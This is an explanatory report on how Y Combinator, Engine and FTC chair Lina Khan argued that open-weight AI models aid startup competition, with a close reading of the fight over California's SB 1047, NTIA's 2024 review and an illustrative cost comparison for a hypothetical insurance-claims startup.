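# Y Combinator and startup advocacy groups on open models and competition

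## Who the groups are and what Garry Tan asked of Washington in 2024

Some developers of AI models publish them for anyone to download, while others keep their models and sell access. Since 2024, groups speaking for American startups have pressed governments to protect the publishing of models. They argue mainly that it helps competition, because a founder who can download a capable model needs less money to start a company and depends less on the few large firms that sell access to their own. Critics answer that people with bad intentions can download the same models, and some doubt whether the groups speak for startups or for their investors.

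Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in very young companies, and Engine, a Washington non-profit that lobbies for startups, have both made this case. They agree about downloadable models but disagree about how much antitrust law a startup needs.

### Open and closed models

Suppose three people want to sell software that drafts replies to insurance claims. They need a language model but cannot afford to train one.

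The founders could rent a closed model. Its developer keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The founders' software sends each claim over an API, a paid connection to a model that someone else runs, and gets a draft back, and they pay for every request. They can start the same afternoon and need no hardware. But the bill grows with their sales, and the developer can raise the price, retire the model or start selling its own claims software.

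Or they could take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on machines they own or lease. They would pay no fee per request, but they would pay for the machines even when they had few customers. Because they have the weights, they could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example on several thousand old claims and a good adjuster's replies. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they keep the altered weights.

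Engine (2024) told the NTIA, the US agency then studying open-weight models, that some startups build their own specialised models, some license other companies' models, some fine-tune open ones and some combine these approaches.

Most people in the dispute say "open source", a term from software for code that developers publish and let others change. "Open-weight" is more exact, because a developer can publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and code used to produce them.

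### Y Combinator and "little tech"

Y Combinator is an accelerator that takes in companies in batches and gives each one money and roughly three months of advice in return for shares. Garry Tan, its president and chief executive, described the business in a May 2024 talk, which The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. published as *Executive Conversation* (2024). About 27,000 companies applied every six months, and the latest batch at the time had 260, each of which got half a million dollars. When Tan and a co-founder went through the programme in 2008, Y Combinator paid $15,000 for 7 percent of their company. The returns come from a few very large successes. Airbnb, for example, took about $17,000, and Tan said the resulting stake was worth more than $2 billion when Airbnb went public.

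Tan was the tenth employee of the data firm Palantir, sold a blogging company to Twitter and co-founded a venture capital firm before returning to run Y Combinator. Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, works full time in Washington, but Tan told the Club that this was probably only his third visit to the city.

Y Combinator gains when models get cheaper because it owns small stakes in thousands of companies that now buy them. Tan wrote in *Why YC went to DC* (2024) that it expected to fund more than 500 companies in 2024, almost all of them connected with AI.

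Y Combinator's history also ties it to closed models. Tan told the Club that OpenAI was a "YC spin out", that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once held Tan's job, and that Y Combinator alumni had started Anthropic. He did not tell the audience whether Y Combinator owned shares in either company. One of the successes he mentioned was Casetext, a legal software company that was among the first to get access to OpenAI's closed GPT-4. It was sold to Thomson Reuters for what Tan put at $600 million. A Y Combinator company can therefore do very well by paying for access to a closed model, but Tan feared a market with only one or two suppliers.

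Tan calls the companies he speaks for "little tech", a label the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also uses. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, a16z wrote that a new federal board on AI safety and security had 22 members and nobody from a startup, "or what we call 'little tech'". It also accused the largest firms of giving defence and security agencies a message against open source. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, an account of Y Combinator's Little Tech Competition Summit of April 2025, noted that the term has no strict definition. Speakers at the summit ranged from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to the Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The label can cover both a three-person company and the firm that financed it, even one as large as a16z, which raised more than $7 billion in 2024.

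### Tan's three requests

Tan published his post on 3 June 2024, a few weeks after he and his colleagues met White House officials and leaders of both parties. Immigration also came up in those meetings, but the post sets out three requests.

Tan first asked officials to prioritize "open source models" and more tailored AI applications. He argued that open models let outsiders inspect and change what they use, while closed ones, "often favored by large tech companies", can limit competition and concentrate power. However, Meta, one of the largest tech companies, was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time.

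Tan acknowledged concerns about bad actors getting hold of open models, but wrote that those concerns "have so far proven to be overblown". He gave no evidence for this, and the claim covers only the record up to mid-2024. A lack of disasters by then supports his case only if it means the danger is small. It could instead mean that the models people could download at the time were not yet good enough to be dangerous.

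Tan had been more careful at the Economic Club twelve days earlier. He allowed that AI probably did carry risks of bioterrorism and cyberattack, said that regulation was likely necessary, and praised large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. He objected to rules aimed at a "sci-fi concern" that was not yet present, and singled out bills in California. Y Combinator soon took that complaint further in its letter against the state's SB 1047. Tan also said he had nightmares about a few dominant models taking the whole market. That monopoly was a prediction too, so he was asking officials to act early on one prediction and wait on the other. The post doesn't defend this position, though one could defend it by pointing to software's long history of dominant platforms (he cited Microsoft's treatment of rivals on Windows).

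The second request was for "forceful remedies" against the largest firms. Tan wanted the government to require these firms to make their products work with competitors' products, and to curb self-preferencing, where a company that runs a marketplace, search engine or operating system favours its own products there. This complements the first request, because free weights make the claims software cheaper to build but don't help its founders if a phone maker or search engine keeps them from reaching customers. Tan's favourite example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he thinks stayed poor for years because Apple kept out competitors' better AI.

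Tan named the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as a model for the remedies, and wrote that Big Tech lobbying "killed" it "at the eleventh hour in 2021". The year is wrong, because although a House committee forwarded a version in 2021, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved its own in 2022 and that bill died later, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The Senate committee did not take up a 2023 version. Y Combinator had backed the bill before Tan's post, signing a letter for it in January 2022, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the sponsors.

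Klobuchar and Senator Chuck Grassley reintroduced the bill in June 2026. It would cover only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and a very large American audience. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists Y Combinator among the endorsers. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

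Tan's last request concerned noncompete clauses, which bar employees from joining or founding a competitor for some time after they leave. The FTC had just issued a rule banning them, and Tan wanted more steps of that kind, with "no carve outs, no limitations, no exceptions". The ban never took effect. A federal court in Texas set it aside in August 2024, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. Engine's position is similar to Tan's but milder. It has told the FTC that overly broad noncompetes harm innovation by limiting workers' mobility.

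### Engine and its funders

A group of startup chief executives, early-stage investors and policy specialists created Engine in 2011. It has a staff of six, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023). It collects founders' accounts, brings founders to meet members of Congress and files comments with agencies.

The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability reported in *CfA Releases Report Showing “Startup” Lobbying Group Engine Deeply Tied to Google* that Engine's two legal arms took in $4.4 million between 2013 and 2015 without disclosing their donors. In *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), it wrote that Google had disclosed funding Engine every year since 2013, but not how much. The watchdog charged that Engine led fights that benefited Google, including some that Google did not want to wage in its own name. Evan Engstrom, then Engine's executive director, told The Intercept (2018) that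 the group based its positions on the interests of startups in its network, "not the positions of our funders". Engine's best example of this was net neutrality in 2014, when it backed strict regulation of broadband providers and Google held back.

Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, had helped pay for the watchdog's project on Google, Fortune (2016) reported. That is a reason to be wary of the watchdog's conclusions, but not of the Google disclosures it collected. Those disclosures are old, though, and show little about who funds Engine today.

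A more recent tie bears directly on open models. In January 2023 Engine published *Tools to Compete* with the research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include large technology firms. The report describes the free and cheap services that new companies build on. CCIA contributed the analysis of cost savings, and Engine surveyed startups in its network. Engine's 2024 comments to the NTIA cited the report as the source for the claim that open source software had cut the cost of starting a software company by orders of magnitude. The claim may well be right, but Engine's argument that openness keeps incumbents from entrenching themselves relies here on a study it wrote with the incumbents' trade association.

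### Where the groups part on antitrust

Engine does not share Y Combinator's enthusiasm for tougher competition law, and the two differ most on acquisitions. Engine (2023) told a House subcommittee that the FTC's growing scepticism toward mergers was "alarming for startups". Founders and investors need an exit, a way to turn their shares into money, and Engine wrote that the overwhelming majority of successful exits are acquisitions. It added that a sale is often the only successful exit available outside hubs such as Silicon Valley and New York. The money and people then go into new companies. Later that year Engine asked the antitrust agencies to revise their draft merger guidelines, arguing in *Startups say acquisitions are beneficial, shouldn’t be made harder* that the guidelines would rule out potential buyers. It was still publishing founders' defences of acquisitions in June 2026.

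The founders whom Engine quoted to Congress had sold their companies, one of them to Microsoft, and were glad they had. Their accounts are good evidence of what a sale does for the seller, but not of what it does to a founder whose competitor is bought by Microsoft and gains Microsoft's distribution.

In 2026, Y Combinator co-sponsored SB 1074, a California bill to ban self-preferencing by trillion-dollar platforms, according to Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026). The bill's author was Scott Wiener, the state senator whose SB 1047 Y Combinator had fought two years earlier. SB 1074 stalled in April on a 3–3 committee vote, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). Engine wrote to the legislature against AB 1776, a broader expansion of the state's antitrust law, arguing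 that legal uncertainty and potential for abuse would make startups less competitive. Governor Newsom signed AB 1776 in September, according to LAist's *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). Opposing one of these bills does not commit a group to opposing the other.

Engine has not always sided with the large firms either. CCIA signed the *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), but Engine did not. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, organised the letter against the bill Tan had named.

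Y Combinator's own position on acquisitions is less clear. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF that the little-tech campaign is "not really about competition" and serves to secure the exits that venture capitalists want. The passage Karpf cited, a complaint that regulators block startups from selling themselves to large companies, comes from a16z's agenda, not Y Combinator's. Tan's 2024 post does not mention mergers. But Y Combinator earns money when its companies sell themselves, as Casetext did, and a remedy against self-preferencing does not reduce that income.

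If Engine is right that most successful startups are eventually sold, cheap open models could bring many more companies into the market without many more of them staying independent.

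## Y Combinator's letter against California's SB 1047

On 21 June 2024, eighteen days after Garry Tan published his requests to Washington, Y Combinator publicly opposed SB 1047, a bill in its home state of California. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The state senate had passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Its author, Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco in the senate, meant it for a handful of big laboratories, but Y Combinator argued that it would also hurt startups and open-weight models.

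### What the bill required in June 2024

The bill was changing the week of the letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written by committee staff for a hearing on 18 June, sets out the text with the committee's proposed changes. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) dates the next amended version 20 June, the day before the letter.

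The duties applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that make up training), using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A model was also covered if a developer made it by fine-tuning a model that met this test with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations. The committee's staff wrote that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations.

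Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

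The bill then required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

### The letter and the reply

Y Combinator addressed the letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, counted more than 140 founders among the signatories. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports "more than 130" founders, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports over 140 companies.

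Y Combinator's Luther Lowe called the letter a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours. ITPro reported that Y Combinator wrote it. Both may be true. But 48 hours was not long to study a bill that legislators were still rewriting, and some of the letter's claims reflect that.

Wiener replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that Y Combinator had been among the first groups he approached in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Tan dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement very concerned about AI catastrophe, as "EA just doing EA things".

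### Jail and liability

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". He replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so developers would not commit it by making an honest mistake about what a model can do, or because someone later used the model to cause harm.

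The text supports him, because it required the officer who signed the certificate to describe the critical harms the model might cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. If the officer wrote that the protocol might fail and it later did, that statement was true.

A milder complaint is fair, because the officer also had to swear that the company had met duties defined by words such as "reasonable". Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that the standards were "frustratingly vague". But the officer swearing to them would have worked for a company that had spent over $100 million training a model.

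The founders also wrote that whoever misuses a model, not its developer, should be held responsible for the harm, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener replied that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He wrote that SB 1047 only let the Attorney General sue if a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill was broader than he made it sound, since the Attorney General could also act on an imminent threat to public safety before any catastrophe, according to the committee's summary.

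### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

The letter's most important claim for open-weight models was that the shutdown duty and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies that others have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have made it impossible to lawfully publish a covered model.

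Legislators had already tried to fix this. An amendment in early June exempted models whose developers did not choose their licensees case by case, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. The committee then redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the covered model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, the shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's machines, as Wiener correctly said.

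He did not really answer the part about safety evaluations. He pointed to an advisory council on open source and a board seat for the open source community, but neither changed what a developer had to do before publishing. The developer needed safeguards against critical harm by the model or its derivatives. It could not publish if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative could cause or enable such harm, and derivatives included copies whose new owners had removed the safeguards. This rule was harder to meet for a company that published its weights, because it could not watch for misuse or cut off a customer as a company selling access through an API can.

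Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tuned copies of a model until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee's staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that whole range of fine-tuning.

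Other opponents described the problem more accurately than Y Combinator did. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) granted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. That outcome would have depended on how much risk courts considered unreasonable, which no court ever had to decide.

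### Borders, ordinary software and the threshold

Y Combinator predicted that AI companies would leave California because "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written". This misread the bill, whose definition of "developer" has no condition about location. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. A company could perhaps have avoided the bill by giving up its Californian customers, but not by moving to another state.

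The claim about ordinary software also fails. Y Combinator wrote that the label "frontier model" could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm, and that courts could easily stretch the bill to "even pedestrian software". Wiener answered that the bill did not use the term. It did, but only in the names of new state bodies such as the Frontier Model Division, and the bill's duties applied to covered models. The definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include a search engine, but its owner would have had no duties unless the system also met the thresholds for operations and cost.

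Wiener conceded more on the computing threshold. Y Combinator objected that 10^26 operations might not reflect the abilities or risks of future models, and Wiener wrote that he could "understand this concern". He defended the number as a clear way to exempt models that current evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm. President Biden's executive order used the same figure, and the Frontier Model Division could change it from 2027. The committee's staff acknowledged the threshold's weakness more openly, writing that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless.

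Until 5 June the bill had also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The California Legislature's 5 June version removed this test and added the $100 million minimum for training costs. The change protected startups from being covered unknowingly, since a developer would know if it was spending that much on training. But it also excluded any developer who found a way to reach the same performance for less than $100 million.

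### Engine's argument and a worked example

Wiener usually answered Y Combinator by saying that the bill did not apply to startups. Engine responded to this better than Y Combinator did. In *SB 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 6 August, Engine's policy director Nathan Lindfors accepted that the bill would at first reach very few developers but argued that startups would still suffer. A startup that builds on someone else's model skips the most expensive part of the work. If the threat of penalties discourages large firms from training or publishing models, the startup has fewer models to choose from, and its suppliers have less competition.

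If the insurance startup from the previous section had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, the bill's fine-tuning rule would not have applied. The rule applied only to models that were already covered. Llama 3.1 405B was not covered, because Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, or 38 percent of the threshold.

The startup would have been far below the limit in any case. If it had 5,000 old claims with replies, at 2,000 tokens each, it would have 10 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) per token. With the model's 405 billion parameters, the job would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25.

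Now suppose Meta trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million. The startup still has no obligations under the bill, because its fine-tuned copy is only a derivative. But Meta has to test whether other people could make the model dangerous by altering it, and it can't release the model if the risk is unreasonable. It could be fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus any damages. Meta could reduce its legal risk by keeping the weights private and selling access to the model, and the startup would then have to pay for that access instead of running its own copy.

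Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta knew its own plans best, but it also wanted the bill to fail. Wiener noted that the large labs had already publicly promised to do the safety testing. If so, the testing requirement would have deterred them little, and the remaining deterrents would have been the penalties and the responsibility for models other people derived from theirs. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Goldman that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers train models too. They would probably have found that responsibility harder to handle than Meta would.

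Some of the arguments in Engine's letter were weaker. Lindfors objected to making developers certify a model's safety before training it. The June amendments had removed that requirement, although a developer still had to write its safety protocol before training. He also warned that the bill would reach more companies as computing got cheaper and regulators adjusted the thresholds. But the bill only covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Frontier Model Division had no power to change that figure. A training run that cost $110 million one year might cost $80 million the next and no longer be covered. The coalition letter's signatories had noticed this and called it "nonsensical" that a competitor could train a model six months later and face no regulation.

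### The August amendments and the veto

The Assembly amended the bill twice more, on 19 and 22 August. The final text required a "statement of compliance" and no longer mentioned perjury. The shutdown duty now applied expressly to a covered model "controlled by a developer", whereas the June definition had used those words only for derivatives. Anyone fine-tuning a covered model would take on a developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million on computing. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance".

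The amended bill also dropped the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked for its removal, and Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to it, The Markup reported.

Some changes went against the bill's critics. Outside audits would begin in 2026, two years earlier than in the June text, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction for a violation without first showing harm or an imminent threat.

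The claims about jail and the kill switch no longer applied after the August amendments. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and the responsibility for derivatives, but it now banned release only if a derivative "will cause or materially enable" critical harm, where the June wording had been "can cause or enable". Engine's indirect argument therefore still applied, but with less force.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or made critical decisions,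 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Newsom's reasons overlap with the startup groups' case on two points. Y Combinator had also doubted the threshold, and Engine had asked the state to regulate risky uses instead of the technology. But Newsom objected that the bill might miss dangerous models, while Y Combinator had warned that it might cover harmless software.

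AI researcher Andrew Ng thanked Tan for having "organized the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill" in Ng (2024), *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Ng was an ally in opposing the bill, and he also thanked a16z's Martin Casado and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill too. Nothing in Newsom's stated reasons shows that the founders' letter changed his mind.

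### SB 53 and the threshold in 2026

Newsom also convened a group of experts that September, and Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which became law in 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the law makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who disclose dangers. The Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches, but the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, the kind of liability that Y Combinator and Engine had fought hardest.

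The evidence about the threshold is now better than what either side had in 2024. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought that Anthropic's largest had probably used more.

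If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the models below its compute threshold would have been exempt throughout 2026, because the state could not change the threshold until 2027. Y Combinator was right that a count of operations would be a poor guide to what later models could do. But this does not support its fear that the bill would reach too far, since the threshold would have exempted some of the most capable models in the world. The performance test that legislators deleted in June 2024, partly to reassure startups, might have covered them.

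McCandlish's statement also weakens Engine's argument. If a developer can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it could have published the weights without any obligations under SB 1047, and startups could have built on the model. But this would have helped startups only if a firm as efficient as Anthropic had been willing to publish its weights, and Anthropic does not publish its own.

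## Engine's filings and Lina Khan's speech: how open models are said to lower entry barriers

In its letter on SB 1047, Engine assumed that startups benefit when other companies publish models. It had explained why four months earlier, in a 27 March 2024 comment for the NTIA's study of open-weight models.

According to Engine, startups that develop AI pay to acquire, store and prepare training data, but they spend most on compute, the processing power that models need. If another company has already trained a model and published the weights, a startup can use that model instead of training its own and spend the money on the part of its product that competitors lack. The three founders with the insurance software could hire a former claims adjuster instead of renting chips for training. Because each new company needs less capital, more companies enter the market, and Engine expected this to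 bring useful products sooner.

The main figure in Engine's comment, taken from a 2023 post by the investor a16z, was that some AI startups spend more than 80 percent of the capital they have raised on compute. "Some" could mean very few. Engine also didn't separate the compute that trains a model from the compute that runs it for customers, even though published weights save a startup only the training compute. *The Big Story*, an Engine newsletter item from the same week, went further than the comment by naming training as the main cost.

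The comment also linked to profiles of nine startups that use AI, for example to monitor bees or detect when an elderly person falls. Engine published them between November 2020 and January 2023, before Meta released its first Llama model. They show that startups use AI, but not that open-weight models helped them. One other link, to an article about eight recently funded startups built on open-source AI, was more relevant.

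Engine also drew an analogy with open source software, which it credited with making software companies far cheaper to start. The analogy works better for building a product than for running it, because a free database runs on a cheap server, while a large model ties up expensive chips whenever a customer sends a request. NTIA's report that July pointed out that the few companies that dominate technology today grew up in an era that embraced open source software, so cheap entry did not stop the industry from becoming concentrated.

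Engine asked for laws that regulate what people do with AI and treat open and closed systems alike. Anyone who uses AI to discriminate by race, for example, already breaks civil rights law, whichever kind of model they use. But the same rule can burden open models more, as SB 1047's duty to guard against misuse would have. Engine acknowledged this in *The pro-startup policy agenda to power AI innovation*, published in March 2025, arguing that liability for users' actions would especially deter developers of open models. Like the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter, Engine wanted to hold the wrongdoer liable instead. That would keep models available, but a victim might never find the person who misused one.

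A larger problem with the cost argument is that Engine mostly compared downloading a model with training one, and few startups face that choice. Engine itself wrote in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, from early 2026, that most startups license a model from a market leader or use an open one. Renting a closed model also avoids the cost of training, so for most startups the case for open weights has to depend on their advantages over renting.

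### Lina Khan's speech at Y Combinator

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, directly addressed renting access to models when she spoke at Y Combinator on 25 July 2024, at Tan's invitation. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), she agreed that open-weight models let developers spend less on training and more on products, and added that they could "liberate start-ups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". A startup that builds on a closed model can suddenly face a much higher price for API access, and she thought this was less likely with an open model.

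Once a startup has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't raise the price of that copy. If the startup doesn't want to run the model itself, it can pay one of several hosting companies to do so. NTIA noted the related danger that a large firm may cut off API access to a startup that threatens its business.

Khan gave no example of a sudden price rise. Customers can also lose access to a closed model because of a government order, which is a different risk from a supplier abusing its power. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline for almost three weeks after the US government issued export control directives. This disrupted organisations that were using them, but the models had been out for less than a week, so most customers could probably go back to older ones. A startup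 running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have been interrupted.

Startups find it harder to escape cloud gatekeepers, the companies that rent out computing power. A startup that has downloaded a model's weights but has no machines still needs one of these companies, though it can move the weights to a cheaper one. Khan told the founders that the FTC had opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and dominant AI firms, and she did not treat open weights as a full answer to this dependence.

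She also gave three warnings, one of them about companies that follow an "open-first, closed-later" strategy. These companies give technology away to attract developers, grow quickly on the users and data this brings, and restrict access once those users can't easily leave. Khan cited an FTC lawsuit accusing Meta of letting outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later restricting the ones that challenged it. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta could cut off an app but no company can take back weights that others have downloaded. It can stop publishing new versions, though, and a startup's copy will then fall behind. The data advantage may also be smaller than Khan feared. NTIA quoted academics who pointed out that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them.

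Khan next warned that a developer can publish weights under a licence that stops others from using them to compete seriously. If the insurance startup's licence forbade it to sell any product that the model's developer also sold, the founders would pay nothing for the model but would lose their business when the developer launched its own claims software. Engine had similarly told NTIA that licence restrictions affect how useful a released model is to startups. The number of downloadable models may therefore overstate how much choice a growing company has.

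Finally, Khan warned that people would use open models for crime. She said people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," she told the founders, seven weeks after Tan had called worries about bad actors and open models overblown. NTIA supported her on the images, reporting that anyone with a set of pictures could fine-tune an open model to produce them at little or no cost, and that the volume could overwhelm the police. One such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had only 860 million parameters, so a law aimed at the largest models would not have covered it. The evidence on voices is weaker, because the fake robocall of President Biden that NTIA described came from a closed model.

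Khan's speech had no legal force, and in it she announced no rule or lawsuit about open-weight models. To make a rule, the FTC has to propose it, take public comments and approve it by a vote of its commissioners. A court can still strike the rule down, as one did with the noncompete ban a month after Khan praised it to the founders.

### Which costs fall and which remain

Open weights help most with building applications. NTIA expected them to lower the cost of entry for companies selling chatbots, legal analysis or customer service tools, and perhaps to make switching suppliers easier. It thought the markets for these products might become more competitive even if only a few companies kept training the underlying models.

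NTIA expected little change among the companies that train the most advanced models. A startup that downloads a model still can't afford to train the next one. Meta planned to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the government's proposed research resource for AI had a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, and leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also said that relying on open models could weaken the incentive to pay for expensive research. If so, fewer companies would make new models later, even though startups would have more to download now.

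Open models also don't remove the cost of chips. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) noted that a company needing large amounts of compute must often sign a long contract with a big cloud provider. Many startups can't afford one. Engine wanted the government to provide compute or data directly to startups, which implies that free weights are not enough.

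The startup then has to find customers. The Action Plan says AI was held back by slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily by a shortage of models. Insurance companies are organisations of that kind. If the founders need a year to persuade one to buy, a free model doesn't shorten the wait. Competitors can download the same weights too, including the large software company that already sells to the insurer. More competition may be good for the insurer, but it makes it harder for any one startup to profit.

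For these reasons, NTIA warned that open weights might create only the appearance of competition. Many companies could sell AI products while a few still controlled most of the compute and skilled people.

### A cost comparison

How much a startup saves by using an open-weight model instead of a closed one depends on how heavily it uses the model. The prices below are invented because real prices vary between models and change often, but the calculation is the same for real ones.

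Say the closed model costs 2 cents per insurance claim. A hosting company charges half a cent to run an open-weight model that drafts replies equally well. Running it themselves would cost the founders $4,000 a month for a machine that can handle a million claims and $6,000 for part of an engineer's time.

| Monthly cost | 10,000 claims | 1,000,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $200 | $20,000 |
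| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | $50 | $5,000 |
| Open-weight model run by the startup | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A startup that handles 10,000 claims a month saves $150 a month by using the hosted open model instead of the closed one, a saving that is unlikely to affect whether anyone founds a company. At a million claims, it saves $15,000 a month. Running the open model itself costs more than using the closed model until the startup handles over 500,000 claims a month. It costs more than using the hosted model until the startup handles over six million and can spread the engineer's pay over several full machines.

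At these prices, open weights do little to help a company start but much more to protect its profits as it grows. They also limit the price rises that Khan worried about. If the closed developer doubled its price, a million claims would cost the startup $40,000, and it could switch to the hosting company and pay $5,000 instead. Because the closed developer knows this, it may charge less even to customers who never switch.

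Quality can matter more than any of these prices. Suppose the open model's drafts need one extra correction in every hundred claims, and each correction costs $5 in an adjuster's time. That adds 5 cents per claim, more than three times what the startup saves by switching from the closed model. The founders might eliminate the extra corrections by fine-tuning the open model on the insurer's old claims, but that takes data and skilled work.

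Neither Engine nor Khan cited a study that measured the effect of open-weight models on prices or on the number of new companies. Engine's 2026 posts repeat the claim that open models lower costs, also without a measurement. NTIA called the effect on competition uncertain and wanted more research on market concentration.

The effect of open models on entry barriers is difficult to isolate. Prices also fall when chips and training methods improve, and founders may start AI companies because investors want to fund them. Comparing prices before and after the release of a strong open-weight model would not separate its effect from these others. A better test would compare price changes for tasks that open models do well with those for tasks where customers still need a closed model. If prices fell faster for the first group after the release, Engine and Khan would have better evidence than an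 analogy with software.

### What the government did

NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) announced the agency's report on 30 July, five days after Khan's speech. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" and that it collect evidence so that it could respond quickly to specific risks. This was close to what Engine wanted, but NTIA's stated reason was that models were changing too fast for anyone to tell whether open weights added more risk than benefit, not that open models would make AI markets competitive. Like Engine, it also pointed out that American restrictions would not remove the risks if other countries kept publishing models.

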